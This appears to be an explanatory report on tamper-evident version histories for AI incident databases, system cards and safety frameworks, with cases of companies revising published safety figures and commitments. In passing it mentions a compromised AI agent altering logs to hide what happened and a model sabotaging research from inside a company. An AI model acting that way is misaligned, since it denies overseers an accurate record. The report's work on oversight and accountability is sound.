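# Tamper-evident version histories for AI incident reports and safety disclosures

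## Incident databases, system cards and safety frameworks, and the rules for revising them

Several kinds of public document record how artificial intelligence systems fail and what their makers do about it. Incident databases collect accounts of harm, such as a self-driving car blocking an ambulance. Developers publish system cards when they release a model, reporting the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. Safety frameworks are company policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

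Researchers draw statistics from these documents, and lawmakers have begun to require some of them. But most are on the publisher's own website, where the publisher can replace the text at any time. A reader who returns a year later may find a different figure or a weaker promise, with no sign of when or why it changed. One possible remedy is a public history that lets publishers add new versions but not quietly remove old ones. How much this would add depends on who writes each record now and what rules they already follow when revising it.

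### Who writes the records, and who can change them

The AI Incident Database grew out of a comparison with aviation, which archives and studies its accidents. According to McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), the work began in late 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and later moved to the Responsible AI Collaborative, which exists to run the database. Anyone can submit a source. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. Human editors decide whether a submission describes a new incident, write the record, and can rewrite it later. By mid-2026 the database held about 1,460 incidents.

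The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger collection and uses software for most of the reading. At the time of the same count, its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. A news platform supplies clusters of articles, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. Software also writes summaries. One paragraph in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) covers injured test drivers, obstructed emergency services and a fatal collision across two cities, and ends with the tag "[AI generated]".

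The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically processes news in a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up article that appears a week later can become a second event. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns of errors and omissions, and dates the current method to November 2024. If the OECD changed the underlying model or its instructions and ran old clusters through it again, summaries and labels could change across thousands of entries without anyone deciding to change a particular entry.

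For a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the company Arcola AI runs a language-model classifier over the reports in the AI Incident Database and assigns each incident a type of risk, a cause and a severity. MIT says the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, and advises readers to treat the trends as indicative. The developers have also used spot-checks to improve the classifier. A line on the tracker's chart can therefore move because more harm occurred, because an editor at the AI Incident Database changed something, or because the classifier improved.

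Companies write and host their own system cards and safety frameworks, and can change them without going through an outside editor. The same is true of risk reports, in which a developer makes a broader case about how much danger its models pose. A system card describes tests that have already happened, so editing it alters the evidence. Editing a framework alters the company's promises about its future conduct, which outsiders use as the standard for judging it.

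### Terms for describing a revision

Suppose a system card gives a model's success rate on a hacking test as 12 percent, and a month later the same page gives 21 percent. This is a substantive change, meaning a change to a fact, figure, commitment or attribution rather than to spelling, layout or links. If the company does not disclose it to readers, it is also an unannounced edit. Neither term implies bad faith. The first number may have been a typing error that the company was right to fix, but anyone who quoted 12 percent now has a figure that doesn't match the page.

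A changelog, the publisher's own list of what changed between versions, would help, but it is only as complete as the publisher makes it. A revision history contains every published version in order, with dates, so readers can compare the texts without relying on anyone's description of the changes. By comparing two versions, readers can see that 12 became 21, but they may need the changelog to learn why.

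Some edits are hard to classify as minor or substantive. Replacing "will" with "should" in a safety framework changes one word but may remove a commitment. Replacing a link is also a small edit, but it matters if the old link led to the evidence.

An append-only rule allows new entries in a history and forbids changing or removing earlier ones, but a publisher can adopt the rule and then break it. A history is tamper-evident if its construction lets people detect changes to past entries, even if nothing prevents those changes. Anyone can break the seal on a medicine bottle, for example, but the next person to pick up the bottle will notice. Tamper-proof is a much stronger claim, that nobody can alter past entries at all, and it is hard to sustain for a document on its publisher's own server. An append-only, tamper-evident history can still preserve a false allegation through every version.

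### Why an incident record has to change

An entry in the AI Incident Database consists of reports and an incident record. The reports are news articles, court filings, regulators' notices and social media posts, which editors copy in with their authors, dates and web addresses. Editors write the incident record themselves, giving it a title, a date, a description of roughly 500 characters and a set of tags. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) calls the reports evidence and the record an editorial synthesis. Under its rules, editors may rewrite the record, but they must keep a report's substantive wording and may remove only menus, advertising and similar clutter.

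*Incident 1*, the first entry in the AI Incident Database, concerns the YouTube Kids app. Its description is a single sentence about filtering and recommendation algorithms that exposed children to disturbing videos. Fourteen reports from 2015 to 2018 support the entry, including an online petition, a BBC article and YouTube's own post about its response. The record gives the date of the incident as 19 May 2015. On the same page, annotators using a scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, gave the year as 2016 and marked it as an estimate. Neither date need be a mistake, because the harm built up over years and the two groups chose different points to date it from. One of the fourteen reports had also changed after publication. In November 2017, the website of the television programme Today updated a 2016 story to say that more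 such videos had appeared.

Some uncertainty about AI incidents can never be resolved. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews a collection of more than 750 incidents and describes the cases that editors found hardest. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could not establish when the faulty components had entered the process. They also could not say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The paper distinguishes facts that are unavailable to an editor, such as technical details that a company has not disclosed, from facts that are unattainable. Unattainable facts include the contents of a destroyed log and, often, whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

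One of the classification schemes that the database hosts marks each technical finding as "known" or "potential", and reviewers can upgrade or downgrade it as evidence comes in. This only works if records can change. It also gives readers a reason to want the earlier versions, because a cause that five reviewers have accepted for years deserves different treatment from one that somebody upgraded last week.

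Editors also revise records as court cases progress. While a lawsuit is pending, they write that a company "allegedly" caused harm. If a court finds a violation, they say so directly, and if the parties settle without an admission, they keep the word "allegedly". A rule that froze the first version would preserve the least informed one. An append-only rule is less strict because it lets editors publish a new version at any time, as long as the old one stays readable.

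Small edits to such records can have large effects on statistics. Mengesha and colleagues used the database to set a lower bound on how many conversations between US users and chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching records for 2024, with a harm count of two, and twelve for 2025, with a count between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of those twelve concern individual people, so nearly all of the 2025 count comes from the other six, which include composite accounts based on a warning from the American Psychological Association and on a statement by OpenAI about its users. If an editor split, retagged or withdrew one of the broad records, the estimate could drop by thousands without any change in actual events. An analyst repeating the study a year later would need a way to tell that an edit had caused the drop.

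### The AI Incident Database's rules for editors

In Version 2 of their guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave most of a record unchanged as news comes in. New developments usually enter the record as additional reports, and editors should rewrite the description only when new information changes the essential event, the harm or how AI was involved. They should also choose titles that won't need rewording after a later lawsuit or apology. This avoids many edits that editors would otherwise have to decide whether to disclose.

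Editors are instructed to "correct errors transparently" when a record is wrong, and they should not change an incident's boundary without leaving an editor's note. The boundary is the decision about which events belong together in one record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice is added to the existing record. A disinformation campaign, however, may have its own record while one striking episode within it has another. Changing a boundary changes what the incident's number refers to, so a paper that had already cited the number would then be citing something else.

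It is less clear how far the duty of transparency extends beyond incident boundaries. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the note field sparingly, and notes about later developments are always optional. An editor who departs from the guide's defaults should leave a brief explanation if the departure affects the incident's date, boundary or attribution, the naming of a harmed person, or a merger of two entries. But if an editor stays within the defaults and adds a newly identified developer to an old record, the guide has an instruction to revise the tag but none specifically to write a note about it. Adding the developer is a substantive change by the definitions above, and it could easily go unannounced.

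Later reporting sometimes removes the entire basis for a record, for example by showing that the forensic report behind it was forged or that the supposed deepfake was a genuine video. Editors should then pause the record or revise it to reflect the doubt. If they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved, they may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection. The passage on removal does not mention leaving a public marker in the record's place. Without one, someone following an old citation could find a missing page instead of an explanation that the video was authentic.

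Merging two entities is the hardest edit to undo. Entities are the companies, products, groups of victims and types of system that the database lists in one shared registry, where abbreviations, translations and legal suffixes lead to duplicates. To merge two entities, an editor chooses one to keep and one to delete. The software then points every reference to the kept entity and redirects the deleted entity's old address. Nobody can reverse a merge through the ordinary interface. If the two names turn out to belong to different organisations, editors should stop work and preserve the affected identifiers, because repairing the error may require recovering the database itself. The redirect keeps old links working, but it does not by itself show which incidents used to carry the deleted name.

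Merges also change incident totals. Suppose a company appears under two spellings, with nine incidents under one and four under the other, and one incident carries both tags. A researcher who looked up the more common spelling would count nine incidents before the merge and twelve after it. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers about this, and add that past overtagging and later clean-ups can also change the counts. They advise anyone doing reproducible work to record the date of access or export.

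The database's downloadable snapshots are the closest thing in the guide to a fixed record, and editors use them for audits and historical comparison. Anyone can compare two snapshots to see that a record changed between their dates, but the comparison misses any version that was added and replaced in between. It shows the reason for a change only if an editor wrote it down. The same organisation publishes both the snapshots and the live site, so a sceptic would want a copy held by someone else.

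The page for Incident 1 has a "View History" link beside the tools for adding reports and responses. Under the guide, editors doing large clean-ups of old records should define the scope in advance and keep a recoverable record of the changes. The guide does not specify whether readers can see this record.

Atherton and McGregor's guide ends with a version history that lists the principal changes in Version 2. They ask people who cite the guide to give its version number and date, but the version history has no date for Version 1.

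### Duties under California, New York and EU law

Some company documents now fall under statutory rules on revision. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*) and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

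Those large developers must publish a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what the framework must describe, including the thresholds at which a model counts as capable of causing catastrophic risk, the measures against that risk, and the security around unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a company must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

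This duty to disclose and explain goes further than anything the incident databases face, though it does not require a full revision history. The company must publish the new text and its reasons for the change, but it need not keep the old text online or mark the passages that differ. A reader who did not save the earlier version has to trust the company's account of the change. The duty also covers only "material" changes, and the company makes the first judgment about whether an edit qualifies. A company and its critics would disagree about edits like the swap of "will" for "should".

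Developers may also redact what they publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information themselves for five years.

The act requires developers to publish a transparency report for a new model, with the results of their risk assessments and an account of any third-party involvement. They may do this inside a system card, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The 30-day rule, however, applies to the framework, so a company that corrects a test score in a system card has no matching duty to publish its reasons. Cities and counties cannot fill that gap with ordinances, because the act bars local rules adopted from 2025 onwards about how frontier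 developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the bill digest on Plural Policy.

For incidents, the act instead requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which must also give the public a way to report them. Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The category is narrow, covering events such as the theft of model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control over a model. According to a California State Assembly committee document, "catastrophic risk" excludes anything that rests on information already available in similar form elsewhere. The deepfake scams common in public databases would normally fall well outside this category.

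The reports do not become public either. Mengesha and colleagues found no public disclosure requirement for them, and according to the digest on Plural Policy, the legislature made formal findings to justify limiting access to official records. If a developer sends the state a first account of an incident and later corrects it, outsiders see neither version.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on 19 December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues write that, like the Californian act, it covers only a handful of frontier developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, and does not require disclosure to the public.

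The EU's AI Act covers more companies but produces no more public text. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these reports go to different bodies, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. Public databases fill the gap with incidents drawn from news coverage, which is subject to later correction.

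The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the clearest rule on revisions in this body of law, although the Code is voluntary. Developers can use its commitments to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory that updates its safety framework must include a changelog describing how and why the text changed, with a version number and a date. The same applies to the report it files on each model, the EU's nearest equivalent to a system card. This closes the gap that California leaves around corrected test results. But the full documents go to the AI Office, while the public gets summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The regulator may therefore hold a well-kept version history that the public never sees.

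H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 and still pending, would define many terms, including vulnerabilities, hazards, accidents and adverse events. It would also open a path to federal incident reporting, which would be voluntary at first. McGregor expects a hard political fight over the terms and thresholds, because a written record of harm can be used in lawsuits against the company that keeps it. Paeth and colleagues already planned to align the AI Incident Database's category of "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". A statutory definition could prompt editors of existing databases to reclassify old records, and some events might change category years after they happened.

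## Three positions on permanent public histories

Most people who write about these records accept that publishers must revise them, but they disagree about who should keep the old versions and who should be able to read them. Some want outsiders to be able to detect any rewriting, while others think publishers can keep adequate histories themselves. A third group wants some records to stay confidential or removable. Very few have argued about version histories for AI records in particular, and much of the reasoning comes from journalism, web security and aviation.

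### Every version public, and every rewrite detectable

A company that weakens a promise in its safety framework benefits when readers forget the old wording, and it may be the only party that has every earlier version. On this view, no publisher with such an interest in a text should be the only one keeping its version history.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, records changes to AI companies' safety policies on a dashboard called Watchtower. Writing for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance, and that nothing stops them from weakening a rule once it becomes inconvenient. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, raises the question of what a commitment means "if it can be walked back without public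 scrutiny". Gallagher proposes independent standards and outside verification, but not tamper-evident histories. However, an auditor checking whether a company kept its promises has to know which promises were in force on a given day.

Watchdogs already do some of this record-keeping. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the policies of online services, has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. NewsDiffs, which three people built in 36 hours at a 2012 hackathon, saves successive versions of articles from The New York Times and other outlets and highlights the differences. CJR's *Why ‘diffing’ could make news organizations more transparent* (2015) describes how the site captured a Times story that wrongly described Hillary Clinton as the subject of a criminal investigation. The Times changed that claim within about two hours but took more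 than twelve hours to append a correction.

With a watchdog's archive, though, readers have to trust the watchdog. Engineers who design transparency logs have tried to avoid replacing one trusted keeper with another. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* starts with a failure at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to confirm that they have reached a genuine website. In August 2011 attackers used a false DigiNotar certificate to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the breach for more than a month and had no complete record of the false certificates. Laurie, who worked on the problem at Google, rejected several repairs because they introduced new parties that everyone would have to trust. Google's alternative was a public, append-only log of certificates. Anyone can check whether the operator has altered the log, and can prove it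 if so.

Valsorda, who also writes about transparency logs, points out that trusting an operator means trusting its security and whoever controls it in the future. The argument therefore holds even if an AI company's present managers are scrupulous, because new owners or an intruder could still rewrite its files.

Neither Laurie nor Valsorda is writing about AI safety disclosures. The nearest direct support comes from *Beyond Predictable Paths*, in which Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out how organisations should report attacks on AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. They conclude that incident reports should ideally be "tamper-resistant or tamper-evident", but their main worry is that an attacker or a compromised agent will alter the logs to hide what happened. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025)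 similarly proposes an append-only ledger of agents' decisions, in which each entry is hashed, or reduced to a short fingerprint, and chained to the others. Neither paper applies the idea to a company's own published promises.

### Dated versions with explained changes, kept by the publisher

Anthropic publishes the current and earlier versions of its safety framework on a web page, with the date each took effect. Recent versions come with a redline, a copy that marks added and deleted words. The framework itself, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also contains a changelog going back to the first version in September 2023. Readers can compare the texts and read the company's account of the changes without learning any cryptography. People who think this is enough see little reason to build something more elaborate.

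They also regard revision as healthy. Anthropic calls safety frameworks "an evolving safety tool" and wants legal rules about them to be flexible. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, argues in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that companies do better to be honest about their constraints than to keep commitments they won't follow in practice. It also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

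Internal approval can act as a check before a new version appears. When Obsolete suggested that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, a spokesperson replied that the company had a defined process. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with a trust that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would put part of this approach into law. Developers would have to explain how they modify their frameworks, keep copies of each version for at least five years, and identify and justify any redactions. They would have to publish only the current version, so the law would not guarantee public access to earlier ones.

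*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes versioning in model documentation as "ad hoc or entirely absent", and finds that developers rarely update the documents after major changes to a model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes making the system card a "living document" that records security flaws, hazards and their fixes from one version to the next. A hospital using an AI model would mainly want to know whether the developer had fixed a hazard, and would have much less use for proof that nobody had altered last year's description of it.

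Newspaper editors have spent years deciding which changes need an explanation. Dean Baquet, then executive editor of The New York Times, defended adding context to a published story and called the practice "pretty common" (Fortune, 2016). In 2013, the paper published an editorial saying that the Obama administration had "lost all credibility", then added the words "on this issue" later that day. The editorial page editor, Andy Rosenthal, told the paper's public editor, Margaret Sullivan, that leaving the change unexplained would have been dishonest if the intent had changed, but that it hadn't. According to Gillin (2013), Sullivan agreed that the change didn't need a formal editor's note, but thought the paper should have labelled the piece as updated and added a line giving the reason.

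Sullivan's predecessor, Arthur Brisbane, supported publishing earlier versions alongside explanations, but told CJR that tracking every change could become cumbersome. Comparison software highlights a new comma the same way it highlights the deletion of the word "criminal", so readers facing thousands of edits need someone to say which ones matter. This is the best reason to prefer an honest changelog to a complete but unexplained archive.

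Editors disagree about how much of a story's revision history to show. In 2016 the Times published three different stories in turn under one headline and web address. Its political editor, Carolyn Ryan, told CJR that this was ordinary updating. Andrew Seaman, who chaired the ethics committee of the Society of Professional Journalists, wanted a note on every changed story, preferably with a way to read the original. His standard is close to what a dated, explained history would provide.

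### Some records confidential or removable

Pilots know about many mistakes that never become accidents, and they are more likely to report them if they won't be punished. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and has collected more than two million voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others. Analysts remove identifying details before sharing what they learn, and NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, funds the programme, but NASA runs it, which keeps the reports at a distance from the agency that could penalise the people who file them.

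In a slide presentation, NASA (2017) described the programme as a system for learning, not for accountability or enforcement. This distinction is central to the case for confidentiality. People have good reason to compare versions of a safety framework and hold the company to its promises. But a confidential report of a near miss is useful because someone volunteered it, and a public record of every revision could discourage others from volunteering theirs.

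Several authors want something similar for AI. Robusto, in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a voluntary national hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that does not regulate companies. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and Congress would protect the information by law. Robusto argues that existing databases, which lack such guarantees, mostly collect incidents that have already received media attention. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also suggests that confidential reporting could ease companies' fear of becoming known for building unsafe agents. McGregor's concern about lawsuits, mentioned earlier, is another reason for confidentiality.

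Early reports also contain guesses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Commission treats reporting as iterative, asking companies for a likely cause at first and the definitive root cause in a final report. If the first guess stayed public forever, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to say almost nothing about the cause in its first report.

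Supporters of confidential reporting may also want some reports to be public or mandatory. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Its paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with allowances for privacy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that US aviation reporting also offers limited immunity from enforcement, so confidentiality is only one of the protections that encourage people to report.

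The case for removal concerns people who never chose to appear in a record. A report may name the wrong suspect or reveal a victim's medical history. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits organisations to the personal data they need and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have data about them erased. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes recover identities from data that seemed anonymous, so replacing names with pseudonyms may not be enough. If someone is identified this way ten years after publication, an editor bound by a strict append-only rule could not withdraw the text.

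News organisations accept some of these claims but reject most of them. Kathy English, then public editor of the Toronto Star, told The Signal that she refused about three takedown requests a week. The paper would consider removing a story only if there were serious legal concerns or if someone could make a strong case that their life was in danger. A similar rule would preserve nearly all of an incident database while allowing removal in the most serious cases.

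These papers discuss who may see a report and whether it can be withdrawn. None argues against version histories as such, so an objection to permanent public histories has to be inferred. In any case, confidentiality is compatible with tamper evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues want incident reports to have both, and *Distributional AGI Safety* combines its append-only ledger with incident hubs open only to vetted overseers and approved monitoring systems. A regulator could keep such a history confidential and still tell whether a company had rewritten its first report.

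### Five points in dispute

The disagreement comes down to five questions, most of which evidence could help to settle.

1. How common are undisclosed substantive edits? If they are rare, publishers' own changelogs may be sufficient. To find out, researchers would have to save every version of a fixed set of documents and compare the changes with what the publishers announced. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) did something like this for policy changes at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok. Of its 14 examples, seven came with no advance notice, and LinkedIn did not announce one of them even in the policy document. But the researchers chose examples to illustrate different kinds of disclosure, so the study doesn't give a rate. A change without advance notice may also have been disclosed on the day.

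2. Do notices and histories inform anyone? Laurie warns that "logs are useful only if someone is watching them", and transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, a guide from developers of such systems, adds that "lies can also be recorded in logs". The owner of a website can recognise a certificate that they never requested. A reader who sees a test score change in a system card usually can't tell which figure is right. Useful evidence would include how often readers open old versions, and whether people who relied on a figure stop using it after a correction.

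3. Is the publisher itself a threat to the record? It matters here whether a publisher has left something out of a changelog or has altered the old versions. The Obsolete article's complaint was that Anthropic's main version list did not flag a dropped commitment, although a linked redline discussed it. A cryptographic log would not have fixed that, because the old text was still there. The case for a log would be stronger if independent copies showed that publishers had deleted or rewritten versions in their own archives. If years of comparison turned up no such cases, dated pages would look safer, at least under present management.

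4. Can removal coexist with a permanent history? Eric Price, one of the creators of NewsDiffs, told CJR in 2015 that in three years he had never met a case that required deleting anything. English's three refusals a week show that many people nevertheless want material taken down. The best test would be a working system that had removed harmful text, left a tombstone (a public marker giving the date and ground of removal), and still let outsiders verify everything else. Courts and data protection authorities would also have to accept what remained, since even a marker can identify someone.

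5. Does permanence reduce disclosure? The size of NASA's collection shows that confidential reporting can attract a great many reports, but not how many people would have reported publicly. Pustozerova and colleagues give examples that pull in different directions. They link fears about exposing intellectual property to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention, while EU aviation rules combine a duty to report with non-punitive treatment and mandatory removal of identities. For AI companies, researchers could compare the number and detail of reports before and after a change in publication rules. They would have to separate the effect of permanence from that of legal liability, because Gallagher describes a company meeting a new legal duty with a thinner document than its voluntary one.

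## How AI companies have changed safety documents after publishing them

AI companies have changed test scores within hours of publishing them, removed pledges from their websites and rewritten entire safety frameworks. Sometimes they told readers what had changed, but other times they put the explanation where few people would look, or gave one only after a journalist had compared the versions. Most of these cases were discovered because somebody had kept an earlier copy.

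### Edits without an announcement

OpenAI published the launch post for its model GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, then withdrew it. The post returned later that afternoon with several test results changed. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) traced the edits using snapshots from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages. The launch post is separate from Astra's system card and is partly marketing, but it also gave safety-relevant figures, including a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes things up.

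| Figure in the launch post | First snapshot, 2:23 p.m. | Shortly after 5 p.m. | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Mathematics score, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Mathematics score, Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Mathematics score, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

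Astra's mathematics score stayed the same across versions, but its lead over Fable 5.1 rose from 9.8 points to 19.6, then fell to 14.6. The hallucination rate changed and then returned to its original value, so comparing only the first and last versions would not reveal the change.

Some edits raised the reported scores of Anthropic's models. On HealthBench Professional, a healthcare test, Fable 5.1 went from 56.6 to 58.1 percent and Opus 5 from 54.5 to 56.4 percent. OpenAI also raised the hacking test score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. It later told Fortune that it might change that score back because the higher figure came from a reasoning setting that customers could not use.

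A spokesperson said that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the test run, and that OpenAI had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the late changes, since test conditions often shift in the last days before a launch. These explanations account well for the smaller edits but are less convincing for Fable 5.1's drop of nearly ten points in mathematics, especially as OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards and doesn't run those tests itself.

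The company also changed its explanation for withdrawing the post. It first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and later said it could not disclose the reason but that the test figures were unrelated.

Readers could not tell from the system card which hallucination rate was right. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the card gave barely any details of that test and omitted even the number of questions. They also pointed out that companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get better marketing figures. Chen wants companies to report what changed about a test whenever they revise a score. With such a note, readers could have distinguished a correction from a rerun under more favorable conditions.

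In February 2025 OpenAI edited its system card for GPT-4.5. The original card contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", meaning it was not among the most advanced systems. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that the company deleted the sentence hours later "for reasons unclear". *GPT-4.5*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, linked to the original card so that readers could compare it with the new one.

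The deletion may have been a correction. The Interconnects article itself concludes that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, because it was the largest model the public had ever been able to try. But a sentence about a model's frontier status can affect what readers expect the company to test and publish. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to release externally. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that same month without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

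In March 2025 the Midas Project found that Anthropic, too, had deleted commitments from its website. The company had made them under the Biden administration in 2023, and they included security testing before release. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) also included a reply from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said the company still intended to honour them. If so, its policy stayed the same, but outsiders lost the page they would have used to check it. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) now describes how it meets its voluntary commitments and dates the latest update to 23 July 2026, but a returning reader can't tell from the date alone what changed.

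A tax form that became public in November 2025 gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier filing had included the word "safely". Readers needed the older forms to see that the word was missing from the new one. The US tax authority also had those older forms, so OpenAI could not have removed the word from them afterwards.

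### Disclosures that few readers would find

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous capabilities. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the 2023 promise with the policy then in force and argued that the company had never defined ASL-4.

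An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the safety levels worked. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy still lacked.

Anthropic had disclosed the change, but its two accounts of the March 2025 revision differ. On its version page, Anthropic describes "minor updates", including a new general commitment to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. In the changelog inside the policy document, as printed in the July 2026 edition, Anthropic describes the same commitment but adds that it has dropped the old one. It explains that dangerous capabilities don't naturally fall into discrete levels, so defining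 each level in advance would add needless complexity. Someone who read only the version page would not learn that the old commitment was gone. The changelog also dates the decision to March 2025, five months after the revision that the spokesperson cited.

The article that made the accusation also changed after publication. The author added another response from Anthropic and the point about the linked redline, which narrows the complaint to where Anthropic disclosed the change. A note mentions both additions but does not reproduce the original wording, so readers cannot see how strong the first accusation was.

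Anthropic made another change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect a model's weights from theft. Until then, the only thieves the company had explicitly said it did not have to guard against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general and all state-compromised ones. On the version page, Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and referred readers to the changelog for details.

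Anthropic argued that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to get past a model's safeguards with a clever prompt than to obtain stolen weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights. On the risk of AI systems automating AI research, it worried mainly about a model sabotaging work from inside the company, which does not require theft.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the change was minor. The new wording seemed to exclude any employee with access to systems that process the weights, and outsiders didn't know how many people that was. Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old requirement, but accepted that there were innocent explanations. Greenblatt credited the company for its update tracker, which explained its changes and made them easy to see. The tracker let critics examine the new footnote within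 days, but they couldn't tell whether Anthropic's security had met the old standard on 13 May, because neither version of the policy contained the facts needed to judge that.

A smaller mismatch appeared in April 2026, when Anthropic gave two accounts of the same policy revision. On the version page, it listed two minor updates and said that neither significantly changed the policy's substance. In the changelog, it listed three updates, including one about how it uses internal feedback on its risk reports. It described them as mostly clarifications, but said that the new definition of one capability threshold "involves some substantive changes".

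Readers can check such summaries against the earlier editions on the version page, but as of its May 2026 update the page offered redlines for only four of the seven revisions. It had none for version 2.1, which dropped the ASL-4 promise, or for version 3.0, which made the largest changes, although a redline of a complete rewrite might have been hard to read. The policy requires Anthropic to log the differences between versions and keep the current one on its website, but Anthropic posts the earlier ones voluntarily.

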